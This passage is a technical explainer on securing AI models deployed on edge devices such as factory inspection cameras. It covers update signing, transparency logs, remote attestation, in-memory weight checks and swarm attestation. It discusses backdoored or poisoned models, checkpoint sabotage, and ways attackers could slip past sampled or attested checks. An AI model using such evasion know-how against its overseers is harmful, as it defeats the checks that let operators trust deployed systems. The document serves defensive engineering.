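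The attacker can replay the messages of 11 March, which offer the faulty version 8. Sending version 7 would gain him nothing, because the camera already has it. The company's signatures on the replayed messages are genuine, and every number is higher than the one the camera has stored, so the messages pass the counter checks. Moran and colleagues describe the same threat to devices that have been offline for a long time. The camera can detect the replay because the timestamp of 11 March expired on 13 March.

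The camera needs the correct date to notice that. Its clock may have stopped, and the attacker may be supplying a false time. The original Uptane design therefore includes a time server. The device sends the server a random number, and the server signs that number together with the current time. The attacker cannot reuse a recorded reply because it would contain the wrong number.

If the genuine messages get through, the update proceeds as follows:

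1. The camera obtains the signed time and sets its clock to 4 April.
2. It downloads the new root list and accepts it because three of the old root keys and three of the new ones signed it. If it had missed several root lists, it would go through them in order.
3. It checks the current timestamp, number 244, which has a valid signature, a higher number than 212 and an expiry date in the future.
4. The timestamp leads to the current snapshot, which leads to targets list 16. The camera makes the same checks on both, and list 16 needs signatures from two keys.
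5. It finds the entry for its own chip, downloads version 8.1, and compares the size and hash with the list.
6. It installs the model and stores the new numbers.

The attacker can also keep the camera on version 7 by blocking every message, and no signature scheme can prevent this. The camera can detect that its lists have expired, but it cannot tell whether an attack or a severed cable is the cause. The company has to decide in advance how long a camera may keep inspecting parts with expired lists. A one-week limit would shut down remote plants that have done nothing wrong, but without a limit an attacker could keep a camera on version 7 indefinitely.

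The counters help only if an intruder cannot reset them, so the camera should keep them in storage that its main operating system cannot rewrite. The procedure protects only the installation, so someone with administrator access could still edit the weights later.

### Logs that expose a special release

None of these measures can detect a model that the company's own key holders signed for a single factory. That requires a public record of everything the company signs, such as a transparency log, which is append-only and lets people detect removed or altered entries. If cameras reject any release missing from the log, nobody can give them a special model without leaving an entry for others to find.

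A camera can check that a release is in the log without downloading the whole log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a standard for logging website certificates, arranges the entries in a tree of hashes. With four entries, the log hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs to get h₁₂ and h₃₄. It hashes those two together to get a single value called the root, which the log's operator signs. To prove that entry 3 is present, the operator supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The camera computes h₃ from the release it received, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root, which would be different if anyone had changed an entry.

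The proof that an entry is in the log stays small as the log grows. For a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Sigstore stores the first kind of proof in the same file as the signature, so an offline camera can check it.

For version 8.1, the company expects three entries in the log, one for each chip. If an employee monitoring the log sees a fourth, someone has signed a file that should not exist. The entry does not show which cameras received the file, and they may have been running it for days. The entry is also useful only if someone notices it, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

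A publisher can still show users different models when it logs them publicly, even though Google claims that public logging makes this impossible. The publisher could log two models, both called version 8.1, and send each to different customers. Both would pass a check that the model is in the log, although anyone who read the log could find the discrepancy.

The log's operator could also cheat by keeping two trees and showing one of them only to the victim. Apple bans this for the website-certificate logs that its devices trust, but detecting it requires someone to compare the signed roots that different people received. A factory gateway could do this by collecting the roots from its cameras and comparing them with those at head office. A company that wants to hide its release schedule from competitors can run a private Sigstore log, but fewer outsiders could then notice a second tree.

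### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built this kind of check into its phones. When a request is too demanding for the phone's own model, the phone can send it to Private Cloud Compute, a service Apple introduced in 2024. The phone, which is the edge device here, checks the service's cloud server before sending any data.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes a transparency log of measurements (hashes) of all the code that runs on the servers. Each server signs a statement of the software it is running. A phone compares the measurements in that statement with the log and encrypts its request so only servers with matching software can read it. If an administrator installed unlogged software on a server, phones would stop sending it requests.

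Apple also publishes the software itself so that outside researchers can inspect it. It promises to do so within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if a relevant update becomes available. Phones may therefore rely on a release for weeks before any outsider can examine it, although the log prevents Apple from later denying that it used the release.

The inspection company would have to reverse the direction of the check. A factory's control system could ignore a camera's results unless the camera showed that it was running a logged model. Apple's servers are easier to protect than a factory camera. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it and activating a tamper switch, and inspects the server again when it arrives at the data centre, whereas cameras on a factory floor get no comparable protection.

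Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that on 8 June Apple announced it was extending the service to Google Cloud, using Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple now also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's security chip should not be enough to defeat the check. Some protections were not yet in place at the announcement, and Apple planned to add them during the summer preview period.

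Independent researchers have found gaps in Apple's system. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the tokens a Mac sends to show that it may use the service. When they overwrote the signature on one type of token with zeros, the servers still processed the request, even though Apple's published source code checks that signature. An attacker would still have needed another valid token, and the flaw did not affect the phone's check on the server's software. But the result shows that published source code may differ from what a service runs. The log identifies the compiled software, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds to confirm that it matches the source. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker* reports another flaw, since fixed, that let a tampered research server produce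 the same attestation as a clean one.

### Operators with no common authority

Apple decides which software its phones will trust, and the inspection company decides for its own cameras. Sometimes no single party has that authority. For example, the camera manufacturer, two rival factory owners and an insurer might all rely on the same defect-detection model, but none of them will let another keep the official list of approved versions.

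Each of the four parties could keep its own list of approved versions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), favours letting a model's users set their own rules on whom to trust, because they can then react quickly when a supplier is compromised. But the four lists may come to differ. If a cracked part causes an accident, the insurer may find that one factory had withdrawn version 7 and the other had not, and that the manufacturer disputes the dates.

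A shared ledger gives the four organisations a single record of approved versions. Each holds a copy, and a new entry counts only once enough of them have agreed to it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes how 3f + 1 participants can keep consistent copies even if f of them are dishonest. The four organisations could therefore tolerate one dishonest member, and they would need seven members to tolerate two. If they also require three signatures for each approval, the manufacturer cannot approve a version on its own or change the date of an old entry. A transparency log would let a single publisher add an entry without the others' agreement, and they would have to notice it afterwards.

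Requiring agreement can delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model, because three organisations may have to respond first, which could take a while outside working hours. Cameras with no connection cannot consult the ledger, so they need a signed extract with an expiry date, much like a TUF list. A company that runs its own fleet could get most of the same benefits more cheaply from a signed list and a public log.

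A ledger cannot provide evidence that a camera runs the approved model. Even if the four organisations agree on the hash of version 8.1, a compromised camera can submit that hash every night while running a different model. All four copies of the ledger will then hold a permanent, tamper-proof record of the false report.

### A correctly signed model can already be poisoned

All these protections begin after training. If version 8 picked up the ink-mark backdoor during training, two honest key holders will still approve it because it passed its tests, and the log will show the three expected entries. According to Google's announcement of the signing library, the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

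That condition can fail. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) from which training later resumed. He also points out that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights.

Signed records are more useful after someone has discovered the poisoning. OpenSSF wants publishers to record which data went into each model and to load those records into GUAC, a tool that maps how software components depend on one another. If the company learned that a batch of photographs was poisoned, it could look up every model trained on that batch and every converted file made from those models, then withdraw them in its next targets list. It could do this only if it had kept the records during training and if someone found the poisoned photographs or noticed the model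 misbehaving.

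## Proving what a single device is running

Suppose a camera installed version 8.1 with all signatures valid, and a week later the company wants to know whether the camera still runs it. The company can use remote attestation, in which a small protected part of the device signs evidence of the software and data the device has loaded, and a remote verifier checks that evidence. The protected part does the signing because an intruder may control the camera's ordinary software.

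In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a common vocabulary for this procedure, RFC 9334, known as the RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) architecture. It separates several roles, and one organisation may hold more than one of them. The inspection company might assign them like this:

| Role | Task | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The camera |
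| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software and models | The company's release team, and the camera's manufacturer for its firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against the reference values | A server at head office |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the verifier's result | The controller of the production line |

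Because the verifier and the relying party are separate, two factories can respond differently to the same result. When a camera fails the check, one factory might stop the production line and the other might send the parts to a human inspector.

### A challenge and an answer

Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, a literature review, describe the usual exchange as a challenge and a response. With the RATS roles added, it runs as follows:

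1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the camera.
2. The camera gathers the measurements (hashes) it has recorded since it was switched on, from the first start-up code to the model.
3. Protected hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks that the chip maker vouches for the key, that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and that each measurement matches a reference value for that camera's type of chip.
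5. The verifier sends its result to the line controller, which then accepts or ignores the camera's judgements.

The nonce, like the random number that a camera sends to a time server, prevents replays. Without it, as Banks and colleagues explain, an attacker could collect a signed answer from a healthy device, infect the device, and then send the old answer when asked.

The measurements in step 2 come from a process called measured boot. When the camera starts, code built permanently into the chip hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system, the operating system hashes the runtime, and the runtime hashes the model and its settings. Each measurement goes into a protected register, R, that software cannot overwrite. It can only extend it:

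R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the new measurement, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Suppose an intruder has replaced the operating system. The genuine bootloader hashes the replacement before starting it, so the register already reflects the change when the intruder's code first runs. That code can add false measurements, such as the hash of version 8.1, but it cannot remove the replacement's hash. The camera sends the verifier the full list of measurements, and the verifier repeats the calculation and checks whether the result matches the signed value.

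Nothing measures the first piece of code, so the company has to trust the chip maker for it. The chain covers the loading of the model only if somebody extends it that far, and Agyemang and colleagues found no such check on Apple's devices.

Measured boot also misses an intruder who gets in through a software flaw after start-up, because every boot measurement is still correct. The compromised operating system can then load a new model but record the old one's hash. A camera that loads models while running therefore needs a program that the operating system can't tamper with, such as one inside the TEE, to hash each model.

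The company must keep the reference values up to date. A new graphics driver changes the measurements of every camera that installs it, and if the release team forgets to add the new value, the verifier will reject thousands of healthy cameras. The company must also decide how to treat devices that do not respond. Most protocols treat them as compromised, but Banks and colleagues point out that this is not enough in a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where devices have to stay in service. At factories with poor connections, the local gateway could act as the verifier, using a signed list of reference values from head office.

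### Why the company needs both signatures and attestation

Signed releases show where a model came from (its provenance) and attestation shows what a device has loaded, but either check can pass when something is badly wrong.

If version 8.1 picked up the ink-mark backdoor in training, its hash will still match the reference value, because the release team computed that value from the same poisoned file. Attestation then correctly confirms that an approved platform is running the model the company chose.

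An intruder could leave the model unaltered but replace the program that passes its answers to the line controller with one that changes every "cracked" to "sound". A check of the model alone would find nothing wrong, because its signature would still be valid and its hash correct. Attestation can expose the replacement because the hash of the intruder's program is not on any approved list.

An approved program can still be dangerous. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a September 2026 article from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the example of serving software with a function that exports the model's weights. If the company approves that software, attestation will confirm that it is present, even though it can export the weights.

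### Between the check and the calculation

Even a perfect check at loading covers only that moment. A camera may hash its model at six in the morning and then use the copy in its memory all day. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) says that attestation certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

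Weights in memory can change because memory chips occasionally flip a bit or because a malicious process alters them. For example, a model quantised to 8 bits might store the weight 5 as 00000101. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which the computer reads as −123. Hashing the stored file again would not reveal the change, because only the copy in memory is different.

The gap is wider on machines with a separate graphics chip. Usually the main processor hashes the model in its own memory and then sends it to the graphics chip. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that someone with access to the connection between the two chips, or to the graphics chip's memory, can alter the weights after the check has passed. It proposes computing the hash on the graphics chip, where the model will run.

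That also saves time. According to *Sentry*, an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, partly because common hash functions work through a file from beginning to end. Sentry splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once on the graphics chip, and combines the results in a tree, much as a transparency log does with its entries. In most tests, its fastest variant was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the processor.

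The 269-fold gain is for SHA-3. On the same graphics chip, the gain was at most 30-fold for the more common SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up. Signing the result took 8.94 milliseconds. The fastest variant hashes the weights in place and needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for an 8.6-gigabyte model. Another variant first copies the weights into one continuous block, which takes a further 8.6 gigabytes that few edge devices can spare.

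These gains matter more for a factory gateway with a language model than for the cameras. At the processor's slowest speed in those tests, about 330 megabytes a second, a 20-megabyte defect detector would take 0.06 seconds to hash, and a camera ten times slower would still finish in under a second. Sentry also works only on Nvidia chips, and its tree produces a different value from an ordinary hash of the file, so the company would have to list both values in its manifest.

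A fast hash makes it practical to repeat the check every few minutes, but a change made just after one check goes undetected until the next. The hash must also be computed somewhere an intruder cannot control, because a compromised driver could report the expected value. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* leaves this protection to a future Intel feature that would extend the processor's protected area to the graphics chip.

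### Checking the weights at every read

Two designs from 2026 narrow the gap further by storing check values inside the weights and testing them whenever the chip reads the weights from memory.

*SANAI* (2026) is intended for 8-bit models. It divides the weights into groups of 16, computes 14 check bits for each group from the upper seven bits of each weight and a secret key, and writes them over the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. This takes no extra memory and changes each weight by at most one step. The circuit detects any single flipped bit, including a sign bit like the one that turned 5 into −123. In a chip-design tool, with a small image classifier as the test model, it added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power consumption.

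*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who controls all the memory outside the main chip and can modify, reorder or replay anything in it. The design divides a 4-bit language model into units of 512 weights and hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each unit. Each check depends on the units before it, so an attacker cannot move an old unit to a new place undetected. The chip starts calculating once a unit and the next one have passed, but it holds back the results until it has verified a longer tag covering the whole segment.

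Overwriting the lowest bit does more damage to a 4-bit weight than to an 8-bit one. When Qi and colleagues put the checks in fixed positions in one small model, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 29.5%. Choosing the least harmful bits to flip and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced the rise to 0.07%.

In simulation, the checks added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights of a model with 500 million parameters, compared with 1.95% for a conventional guard that stores its checks separately. But the faster guard, including its buffers, takes up chip area equal to a quarter of the test accelerator's.

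Neither design can help the 10,000 cameras already in the factories, because both need new circuits in the chip. SILK's security analysis assumes that every device has its own key, so each camera would need a slightly different file, and the company could no longer list one approved hash for each type of chip.

### Sampling a language model's layers

Large models seldom fit in the TEE on existing hardware, so moving them there to check them is rarely possible. Arm's TrustZone, a widespread TEE on edge devices, has 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, according to *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter. AttestLLM keeps the model outside the TEE and copies a few layers at a time into a protected area enlarged to 512 megabytes.

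The vendor embeds a watermark in the model, a secret pattern of about 20 bits per layer. For each layer, it feeds in a set of secret trigger inputs, multiplies the layer's output by a secret matrix, and adjusts the weights until the result matches the chosen bits. A penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. The vendor then encrypts the triggers, the matrix and the bits so that only the TEE can use them.

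On the device, a timer inside the TEE starts a check each time the model has produced 100 tokens. The TEE picks some layers at random and copies them in. It stores the right input for every layer, so it can run the chosen layers without running the earlier ones first. It then decodes the watermarks, and if a single bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model and resets the device.

On an eight-core Arm processor, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models. Energy use rose by 7.3% and 7.0%, respectively. Running the whole model inside the TEE piece by piece increased the time by 472.8% and 626.3%.

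Random sampling means that an altered layer can escape for a while. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and AttestLLM checks 4 of them in each round. If an attacker has altered one layer, the chance that a round misses it is 28/32, or 0.875. The rounds are independent, so the chance that r rounds all miss it is 0.875ʳ:

- After 10 rounds (1,000 tokens), it is 26%.
- After 20 rounds (2,000 tokens), it is 0.875²⁰, or about 7%.
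- After 35 rounds (3,500 tokens), it falls just below 1%.

The paper's more reassuring figure of 0.35% after 10 rounds assumes an attacker who altered four layers. Sampling finds changes sooner when more layers are altered, so an attacker who changes only one layer is the hardest to catch.

The TEE could instead shuffle the 32 layers and work through them four at a time, which would reach every layer within eight rounds. But an attacker who could see which layers had been copied would know that those were safe to alter until the next pass, whereas independent sampling can pick any layer in any round.

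### Would a small edit disturb the watermark?

The 7% figure holds only if the check detects an altered layer every time it picks one. Suppose instead that only half of all edits disturbed the watermark, and that the TEE used the same triggers in every round. The other half would leave all 20 bits intact and escape detection however many rounds the TEE ran. Twenty rounds of sampling would also miss 7% of the edits that did disturb the watermark, which brings the overall probability of missing an edit to about 53%.

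Zhang and colleagues report two tampering tests on Llama 3 8B, both involving large changes. In one, they retrained four whole layers, and all four failed the watermark check. In the other, they retrained the entire model, and about 85% of the watermark bits were still correct, or roughly 17 of the 20 in an average layer. If training that touches every weight disturbs only about three bits per layer, changing a handful of weights could plausibly disturb none, but they did not test an edit that small.

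A layer of this model has more than 200 million weights, and a great many different settings of them will produce the same 20 bits. Zhang and colleagues designed the watermark for a different purpose, which is to stop a reseller from running an unauthorised model on a vendor's hardware. An unrelated model would almost certainly fail, because models without the watermark produced only 56% to 81% of the expected bits and none of their layers passed.

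Hashing the sampled layers would be a stricter check than the watermark, because it would expose even a one-bit change. The TEE has already copied the layer into protected memory, so it could hash the layer and compare the result with one of 32 stored values, which together take up about a kilobyte. Zhang and colleagues compare AttestLLM with running the model inside the TEE but not with hashing the sampled layers, so their results don't show what the watermark gains over this simpler check. Their tests suggest that the watermark doesn't tolerate legitimate retraining any better than a hash would, since every retrained layer failed.

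AttestLLM also uses a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to defend against small edits. The hypervisor monitors the memory that holds the model and blocks the model if anything modifies that memory. But the design relies on the operating system to report accurately on that memory. This may be reasonable against a reseller who wants to swap the model, but it offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

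### Evidence about a single result

The most important question for the line controller is whether a particular "sound" or "cracked" result came from the approved model. Kiri and colleagues address this for very small devices with a *proof of execution*. The verifier sends a challenge and names a program. The device runs the program, and protected hardware signs a statement linking the challenge, the program, its input settings and its output. If anything interferes with the run, the device produces no proof.

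VECODI runs on TrustZone-M, the version of Arm's TEE for microcontrollers, which has tens of kilobytes of secure memory. Earlier designs put part of the model and the software that runs it in that memory alongside the device's keys, so a bug in the software could expose the keys. VECODI keeps the model and its software in ordinary memory and locks the rest of the system out of that memory while they run. They have fewer privileges than the secure area, so a bug in them cannot compromise the keys. The owner has to trust 95.64% less code than with earlier designs.

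On a development board, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%. The total was therefore roughly 1.2 seconds, and the percentage is small partly because the board is slow. A camera that photographs several parts a second would need a faster processor, on which the same 0.83 milliseconds would be a larger share of the total.

The program can read the image sensor directly, which prevents other software on the camera from substituting a stored picture. The verifier does not need to see the photograph, so a customer could prove that its cameras work properly without revealing its products. The proof does not cover what is in front of the lens, so someone could still hold up a photograph of a defect-free part. It also depends on the model's provider having written the program correctly.

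### A whole model in protected memory

Larger devices may eventually be able to protect the entire model. Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) lets a processor create *realms*, virtual machines whose memory the main operating system cannot read or change. Realms offer far more memory than TrustZone. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tested realms with eight models, from a 9-megabyte image classifier to a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters.

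In this design, the device starts a realm from a publicly available software image. Trusted firmware produces a signed report on the realm's initial contents, and the model's provider checks the report before sending the model over an encrypted connection. The model arrives after the measurement, so the report does not include the model's hash. The provider knows which model it sent and relies on the attested software to keep running that model.

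Running a model in a realm took 17–22% more processor instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine. No chip with CCA existed when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they counted instructions in Arm's simulator, and they warn that the count does not predict running time on a real device. Both setups used only the main processor. Realms could not yet securely use a graphics chip or AI accelerator, and for a camera that normally relies on one, losing it could slow the model by much more than 22%.

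A realm protects the model and the calculation, but Abdollahi and colleagues note that their system does not protect the source of the input. They also leave physical attacks out of scope, as do Kiri and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. This is a serious omission for a camera on a factory floor, because published physical attacks have weakened some TEEs. A valid attestation from a camera that strangers can handle is therefore weaker evidence than the same attestation from a server in a locked room.

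### Weights that expire without fresh evidence

The company can also check a camera before giving it a usable model, rather than only afterwards. The company sends the weights encrypted, and a server called a key broker releases the key only to a device that presents acceptable evidence.

The Agentic AI Foundation's article describes one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft specification that has not reached version 1.0. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may run them. A release goes like this:

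1. The device asks for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge that it will accept only once.
2. The protected software on the device creates a temporary pair of keys and returns attestation evidence tied to the challenge and to the public key of that pair.
3. The broker checks the evidence against the manifest and looks for any revocation.
4. It encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching temporary secret key can read it. An intruder who forwards evidence from a healthy camera receives a sealed key that he can't open.
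5. The device has to renew its authorisation within a set time. If it fails to, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

Renewal is useful when the company has lost contact with a device, because a thief who takes a camera home can block an order to delete the model but cannot produce a renewal. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the provider builds a validity period or a maximum number of uses into the realm's software.

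Choosing the interval involves the same compromise as deciding how long a camera may work with expired update lists. If the authorisation lasts three days, a stolen camera keeps a working model for at most three days, but a remote plant that is offline for a month loses its inspections for most of that time. The company could set different periods for different sites or let a factory gateway renew the cameras' authorisation locally, though this would give attackers a reason to target the gateway.

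Expiry also depends on a clock that the thief cannot stop and on software that actually erases the key. The article acknowledges that a Python program recording a key as wiped does not prove that the memory is empty. In its demonstration, the broker released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. The demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, with no model or protected hardware, so it tested the broker's decision but not the protection of the weights.

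Withholding the key protects the company's model from unapproved software, but an intruder can still install his own model, which needs no key from the company. To protect the production line, the line controller also has to require fresh evidence from each camera and ignore any camera that cannot supply it.

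## Checking thousands of devices at once

The inspection company can attest its 10,000 cameras one at a time. If each camera sends 2 kilobytes of evidence and a server takes a millisecond to check it, the whole fleet produces 20 megabytes of traffic and ten seconds of work. Attesting devices individually becomes a burden when they run on batteries, share a slow radio channel or can reach only their neighbours, as sensors spread over an oil field might. If they can reach only their neighbours, the few devices nearest the verifier have to relay the other devices' evidence, and their batteries run down first.

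Small devices may also have to stop their normal work to measure themselves. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) gives the example of an 8-megahertz chip that needs 7 seconds to measure 10 kilobytes of memory. Devices that are asleep or out of range miss the challenge. A central verifier is also a single point of failure. While it is down, nobody checks the fleet, and an intruder who controls it can declare every device healthy.

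Collective attestation, also called swarm attestation, shares the work of checking devices among the devices themselves. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 such protocols published between 2015 and 2022.

### How much the verifier learns

Researchers call the amount of detail in the verifier's result the *quality of swarm attestation*. At the lowest level, the verifier gets a single yes or no for the whole fleet. At the next level, it gets one answer per group, such as one per factory. The third level lists the status of every device, and the highest adds a map of how the devices are connected. Ahmadi and colleagues know of no protocol that provides this map.

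Short answers save little traffic for 10,000 cameras, since a list with one bit per camera fits into 1,250 bytes. A single yes or no would also tell the company very little, because some cameras will be broken or disconnected on any given day and the answer would nearly always be no. One of the 40 protocols, CoRA, gives a single answer first and looks for the devices responsible only if that answer is bad.

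### Neighbours that check one another

*SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented the first protocol of this kind. When a device joins the network, it exchanges certificates with each neighbour. Each stores the hash of the other's approved software, and the two agree on a shared secret key. To check the fleet, the verifier sends a challenge to any one device, which passes a request to its neighbours, and they pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first device to contact it as its parent, so the requests form a tree that reaches every device once.

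In an example network of seven cameras, A to G, an intruder has altered E. The verifier contacts A, A contacts B and C, B contacts D and E, and C contacts F and G.

1. B checks D and E against the hashes it has stored. D passes and E fails, so B reports that 1 of 2 passed.
2. C reports that 2 of 2 passed.
3. A checks B and C, which both pass, and adds everything up: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 of 6.
4. A signs this total together with its own measurement. The verifier expected 6 of 6, so the fleet fails.

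The verifier learns that one camera failed, but not which one. Asokan and colleagues describe an extension that adds the names of failed devices to the report, which suits fleets where few devices fail.

SEDA requires every camera to have a small protected area that measures the software, keeps the keys and computes the totals. Otherwise E could falsely report that it passed the check, or B could do so on E's behalf. SEDA also works only if the connections between cameras stay the same during the check and nobody physically tampers with a device. Staged rollouts add a problem because a camera that installs version 8 has to send its new certificate to all its neighbours. Any neighbour that misses the message will still check for version 7 and fail a healthy camera.

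Asokan and colleagues built SEDA on two research designs for small processors and simulated fleets of up to a million devices. On the faster design, a million devices arranged in a tree finished in under 2 seconds. The shape of the network made a large difference on the slower design, where a million devices in a single chain took days, while the graphs show trees finishing within 25 seconds. Those tree results are probably too optimistic, because the paper estimates that the first device would need 56.9 seconds just to sign the result.

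### One signature for the whole fleet

In SEDA, a thief who extracts the keys from one camera can falsify the results of every camera below it in the tree. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removed this weakness by giving each device its own signing key and combining the signatures. Ordinary routers, which the company does not have to trust, can combine the signatures.

The combination relies on a property of exponents. Camera i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key g^xᵢ. It signs a message M by computing H(M)^xᵢ, where H converts the message into a number-like object that can be multiplied. A router multiplies two signatures:

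H(M)^x₁ × H(M)^x₂ = H(M)^(x₁ + x₂)

The verifier multiplies the public keys in the same way to get g^(x₁ + x₂). It then uses a function called a pairing to check that both results contain the same sum, without revealing any of the secrets. This works for any number of cameras, and the combined signature stays at 32 bytes.

The cameras have to sign the same message for this to work, so the request includes the list of approved configurations. A camera whose software is on the list signs a hash of the whole list, together with the verifier's challenge. A camera with other software signs the hash of its own configuration instead. Each such camera adds its 32-byte public key to the report, and each distinct unapproved configuration adds another 20 bytes. If ten cameras had the same altered software, the report would take 32 + 320 + 20 = 372 bytes and identify all ten.

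During the rollout, versions 7 and 8 are both on the list, so cameras with either version sign the same message and the verifier can't tell them apart. The company could list only version 8 and have the other cameras report themselves as exceptions. With 5,000 cameras still on version 7, the report would grow to about 160 kilobytes, which is still manageable.

If a camera doesn't report, its secret is missing from the sum, and the check fails unless the verifier knows which public key to leave out. A compromised router can therefore make the check fail by discarding reports, even though it can't forge them.

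Ambrosin and colleagues implemented SANA for three research processor designs. On one of them, a device took 2.2 seconds to produce its signature. In simulation, SANA checked a network of a million devices in 2.5 seconds.

### Devices that move or sleep

Both protocols need the network to stay fixed while the tree exists, but a network of cameras mounted on delivery robots would keep changing. SALAD, a 2018 protocol, uses no tree. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes how devices that come near each other check each other's software and exchange the proofs they have gathered so far. A robot that meets three others during its shift can bring back proofs about many more, and the verifier can collect them from any participating device.

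SALAD's developers implemented it on a microcontroller board. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, each device has its own key and runs the attestation code in a TEE, and the verifier receives a list. The list can cover only devices whose proofs have reached the device the verifier queries. A robot that has had no contact with other devices will be missing from it, whether or not anything is wrong with the robot.

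In ERASMUS, the scheme by Carpent and colleagues, a device measures itself on a schedule and hands over the results later. Each record contains the time t, a hash of the device's memory at that time, and a check value computed from both with a secret key K:

M_t = (t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t)))

The device can keep these records in ordinary storage. Malware may delete or alter them, but it cannot forge new ones because only the protected measuring code can use K. A missing or damaged record therefore counts as evidence of tampering. A company that switches off its factory cameras at weekends would have to allow for the gaps in their records.

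Regular self-measurement suits a camera that spends a month offline. If it measures itself every hour, it accumulates 720 records of about 72 bytes each, or 52 kilobytes. When it reconnects, the company can see whether the camera is altered now and roughly when the alteration began.

The time between measurements determines how long malware can be on the camera without being recorded. With a check every hour on the hour, malware that arrives at 10:05 and erases itself at 10:55 goes unnoticed, so Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals derived from the secret key. The time between collections determines how long the company may wait to see the measurements. In the worst case, malware that stays on the camera goes undetected for the sum of the two intervals, which would be a month and an hour here.

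The schedule also depends on a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise an intruder could delete an incriminating record, turn the clock back, and have the device produce a clean record for the same hour.

Carpent and colleagues implemented ERASMUS for single devices on two platforms. On a 1-gigahertz board, measuring 10 megabytes took 285.6 milliseconds, but handing over stored records took 0.015 milliseconds. They proposed combining ERASMUS with a collective protocol and staggering the measurements so that only part of a fleet is busy at once, but did not test either idea on a group of devices.

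### What the 2024 analysis found

Ahmadi and colleagues found that protocols with similar aims often provide different guarantees. Most guarantee only that a device reported as healthy really was healthy. They can still report a healthy device as unhealthy, often because they count a missing response as a failure.

A fleet-wide "healthy" result can also be misleading, because almost all the protocols measure devices at slightly different times. Malware could sit on camera B while A is measured, then move to A while B is measured. Both would pass, even though they were never both clean at the same time. Preventing this requires closely synchronised clocks or special hardware.

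Most of the security claims rest on informal arguments or sketches of proofs. Ahmadi and colleagues analysed SIMPLE+, one of the 40 protocols, using Tamarin, a program that checks the logic of security protocols. They confirmed its weaker guarantees for two devices and up to two rounds, and found that it does not provide the stronger ones. All devices in SIMPLE+ share two keys, so one stolen camera would compromise the whole fleet. About two-thirds of the 40 protocols have no defence against physical attacks.

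### Applying this to AI models

Nearly all of these protocols measure program memory, which holds a device's instructions. Only four of the 40 cover the memory that holds data. A model's weights are data, so a camera could pass a typical check with its program intact and its weights altered. SEDA does not depend on a particular way of measuring, so the company could have each camera's protected code hash the model as well. The neighbours would then have to store the model's expected hash.

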